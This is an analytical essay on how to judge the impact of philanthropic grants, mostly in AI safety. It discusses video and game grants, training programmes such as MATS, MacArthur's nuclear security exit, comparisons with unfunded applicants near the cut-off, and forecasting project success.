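The two examples Sempere published show how hard it is to judge a grant's impact, even when the project succeeds. The fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average audience per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but he also had income from supporters, and nobody knew how many viewers became researchers or donors. The fund also gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser said the money kept it open until 2020, when it began to support itself. This is direct evidence that the grant mattered, though it comes from the recipient.

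A $100,000 grant from July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of switching off an AI system was less successful. In the EA Forum discussion *Review of past grants*, the fund's main evaluator for the grant agreed that the creator didn't seem to have done much with the money, and said they probably wouldn't fund the game again. The evaluator also warned donors not to expect anything like GiveWell's rigour from funds focused on the long-term future.

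One bad grant is not evidence of a bad fund, especially when the fund expects many failures. An argument in the same discussion about an earlier game, *Universal Paperclips*, is more revealing. About 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days. One commenter could find almost no lasting effect on AI safety, while the evaluator knew several people who had picked up safety ideas from the game and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. If well-informed people disagree this much about a finished project, counting players, papers or meetings isn't enough to establish what a grant achieved.

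Grantees send the fund progress reports every six months, so much of the information needed for a larger review already exists. A commenter suggested spending 2% of grant money on outside evaluation, or $60,000 for three years of grants at $1 million a year. The evaluation would make up for its cost if its findings made the remaining 98% just over 2% more effective.

### Comparisons that nobody has published

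AI safety training programmes should be easier to evaluate than most grants, because they have many applicants and their graduates' careers are fairly visible. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit, examined 17 of them. None had published a comparison of participants with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims. Funders had put at least $70 million into such programmes.

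MATS was among the more open organisations. In its alumni survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But fewer than half of its alumni answered, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, so they might have entered the field anyway. However, the founder of Apollo Research has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and one success of that size could justify many grants that had no effect.

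Someone from MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme in detail several times but never published the findings. The commenter also doubted that an outside evaluator without deep knowledge of AI safety would do better. Coefficient may well have good reasons for its large grants to MATS, but other donors can't learn from unpublished findings.

MacArthur's exit from nuclear security is a different kind of check, because advisors predicted a funding gap and the money then disappeared. Inside Philanthropy asked grantees from four of the foundation's large programmes what happened as each wound down. They described the nuclear field as facing the most acute problems, partly because it had so few other funders. This supports the advisors' prediction, although people who have lost a grant have an incentive to stress the damage. MacArthur's own evaluation was more positive.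 Neither source includes the number of experts who left or projects that stopped, which were the losses Toma had predicted.

### What a proper check would measure

Evaluators would most need to know how many projects went ahead because of the grant, what those projects achieved, and what other funders did with any money the grant saved them. They could estimate the first by following applicants who narrowly missed getting a grant.

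The audit of training programmes proposes using this design for people. Selection scores are least informative near the cut-off, so people just above and just below it should be similar. In one set of ratings, a senior researcher's later opinions of 60 junior researchers typically differed from the first ones by 1.4 points out of ten, and one of the two who eventually did best was initially rated "below average".

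Funds could do the same with projects. Grantmaking.ai's 2026 round funded 33 projects and left at least 58 endorsed ones without a grant. Suppose that after two years, 90% of the funded projects have gone ahead, and so have 50% of similar unfunded ones. Then 40 of every 100 funded projects would have gone ahead because of the grants. At $30,000 a grant, each additional project would have cost $75,000. Dividing the money by all the funded projects that went ahead would give about $33,000.

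Following up on the unfunded projects would also show how large the gap was. If half found money elsewhere, an estimate that counted every rejected application was too high, but if most were abandoned for lack of money, the fund was right to call them a gap. Evaluators would need to ask who paid for the projects that went ahead and what that funder would otherwise have supported, because *r* depends on the answers and no public database records them.

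In a single round with groups of 33 and 58, chance alone could easily move the 40-point difference by about 16 points either way. One round would also provide little evidence about the total value of the grants if most of that value comes from one project in 40, because a batch of 33 might not contain any such project. Several funds would have to pool their records over several years to produce more reliable estimates.

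Measuring achievement is harder, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by having an AI forecaster estimate a project's chance of success with and without a grant. The forecaster assessed 18 AI safety proposals, each at three levels of funding, which also gives a rough idea of how quickly returns fall as funding increases. FutureSearch, which published the method, counts a project as successful if, before the end of 2028, a named outsider takes a costly public action that relies on the project's work. Transluce, which makes tools for testing AI models, would meet this definition if a leading AI company or a government institute documented using its tools in an official evaluation.

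Anyone will be able to score these forecasts in 2029, unlike most claims about funding gaps. But only one of the two predictions for each project can be tested. Nobody can observe how a funded project would have done without the money, so the forecasts will still need a comparison with similar projects that went unfunded.
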